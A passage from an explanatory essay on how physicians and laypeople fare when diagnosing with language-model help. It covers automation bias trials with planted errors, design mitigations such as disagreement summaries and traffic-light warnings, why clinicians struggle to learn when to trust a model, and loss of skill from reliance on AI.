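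People without medical training seem to gain less. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine.

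The users often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always adopt correct suggestions. A physician knows which details matter, so the physicians' results above may depend on skills that ordinary users lack.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers. They diagnosed six cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

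These physicians scored 14 points lower than the others. If they did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, they must have scored about 28 points lower on the cases with bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none.

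*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. People also deferred more to advice when an answer was hard to check.

Experience somewhat protects experts from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

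Physicians in the first American trial ignored a model that was usually right. Those in the Pakistani trial made the opposite error, following a model that was sometimes wrong. Telling people to trust the model more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other, so they need to know which cases to trust it on.

### What design can change

One way to limit both errors is to show experts where they and the model disagree. In the collaborative trial, the clinician and the model each made a separate assessment, and the model then summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians did about equally well whether they saw the model's opinion before or after giving their own. With this design, they seem to have left fewer good suggestions unused than clinicians in the first American trial, though the two trials differed in scoring and participants.

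Another approach is to warn people about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings by three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

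This is a promising result, but the researchers had planted the errors, and a second model should easily detect such errors in another model's answer. When models make mistakes of their own, they often make the same ones, as the chatbots did on the test of teamwork. If both models made the same mistake, the light would be green for a wrong answer, and physicians might trust that answer even more.

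Explanations have a similar weakness, because a model can explain a wrong answer convincingly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in bad advice. Even so, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that they can help physicians check a suggested diagnosis, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained itself.

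Dividing the work may be more effective than having two judges answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis, results were better by both standards when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, physicians and a formula divided the work this way.

The timing of a model's suggestions may matter as well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a model that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a patient. The study also found signs that the physicians relied too much on the model. Suggestions made this early could influence which questions a physician asks, and therefore what evidence she sees.

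### Why experience may not teach people when to trust a model

A physician could in principle learn when to trust a model by keeping track of who was right. But she can learn which of them is better only from cases where exactly one is right. In the example at the start of this section, this happens with 35 of every 100 patients, and the model is right in 25 of those 35. She would need to learn the outcomes of about 40 such cases to have a good chance of showing that the model is right more often than she is.

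If she learns the true diagnosis of one patient in ten, that would take more than 1,100 patients. Even then, she would know only that the model is better overall, not whether it is better on chest pain or rashes. By the time she had seen enough patients with each complaint, the model's developer would probably have replaced it.

The feedback she does get may also mislead her. If she follows the model's advice to send a patient home and hears nothing more, she may count that as a success. She is also likely to remember the cases in which she overruled the model and was right better than those in which she overruled it and never found out whether she was right. A political analyst or negotiator gets even less feedback.

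When people don't learn the outcomes, they judge advice by how it sounds, and language models sound much the same whether they are right or wrong. An organisation can judge the advice better by pooling its records. A hospital that stored the physician's first opinion, the model's advice and the eventual diagnosis for every patient could estimate within months on which kinds of case the model does better than its physicians, and on which it does worse. A forecasting team could do the same with the questions it forecasts.

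### Loss of skill

People who rely on a model may also become less skilled at working without it. The best-known medical evidence concerns a different kind of AI, which marks possible growths on video during a colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced such a system, physicians working without AI found a precancerous growth in about 22% of examinations, down from about 28% before. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

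In a randomised trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of nearly a thousand Turkish school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the lower exam scores. The students were still learning, so the result may apply better to trainee physicians than to experienced ones.

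Loss of skill would make synergy harder. In the worked example, a physician can improve on the model only with the ten patients only she would diagnose correctly. If she stops forming her own opinion before reading the model's, that number may fall, and she will also get worse at noticing the model's mistakes. Mathematics teachers can detect this decline with an exam. Where outcomes are late or missing, an organisation would have to test for it, for example by regularly asking its experts to judge some cases without the model and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known.
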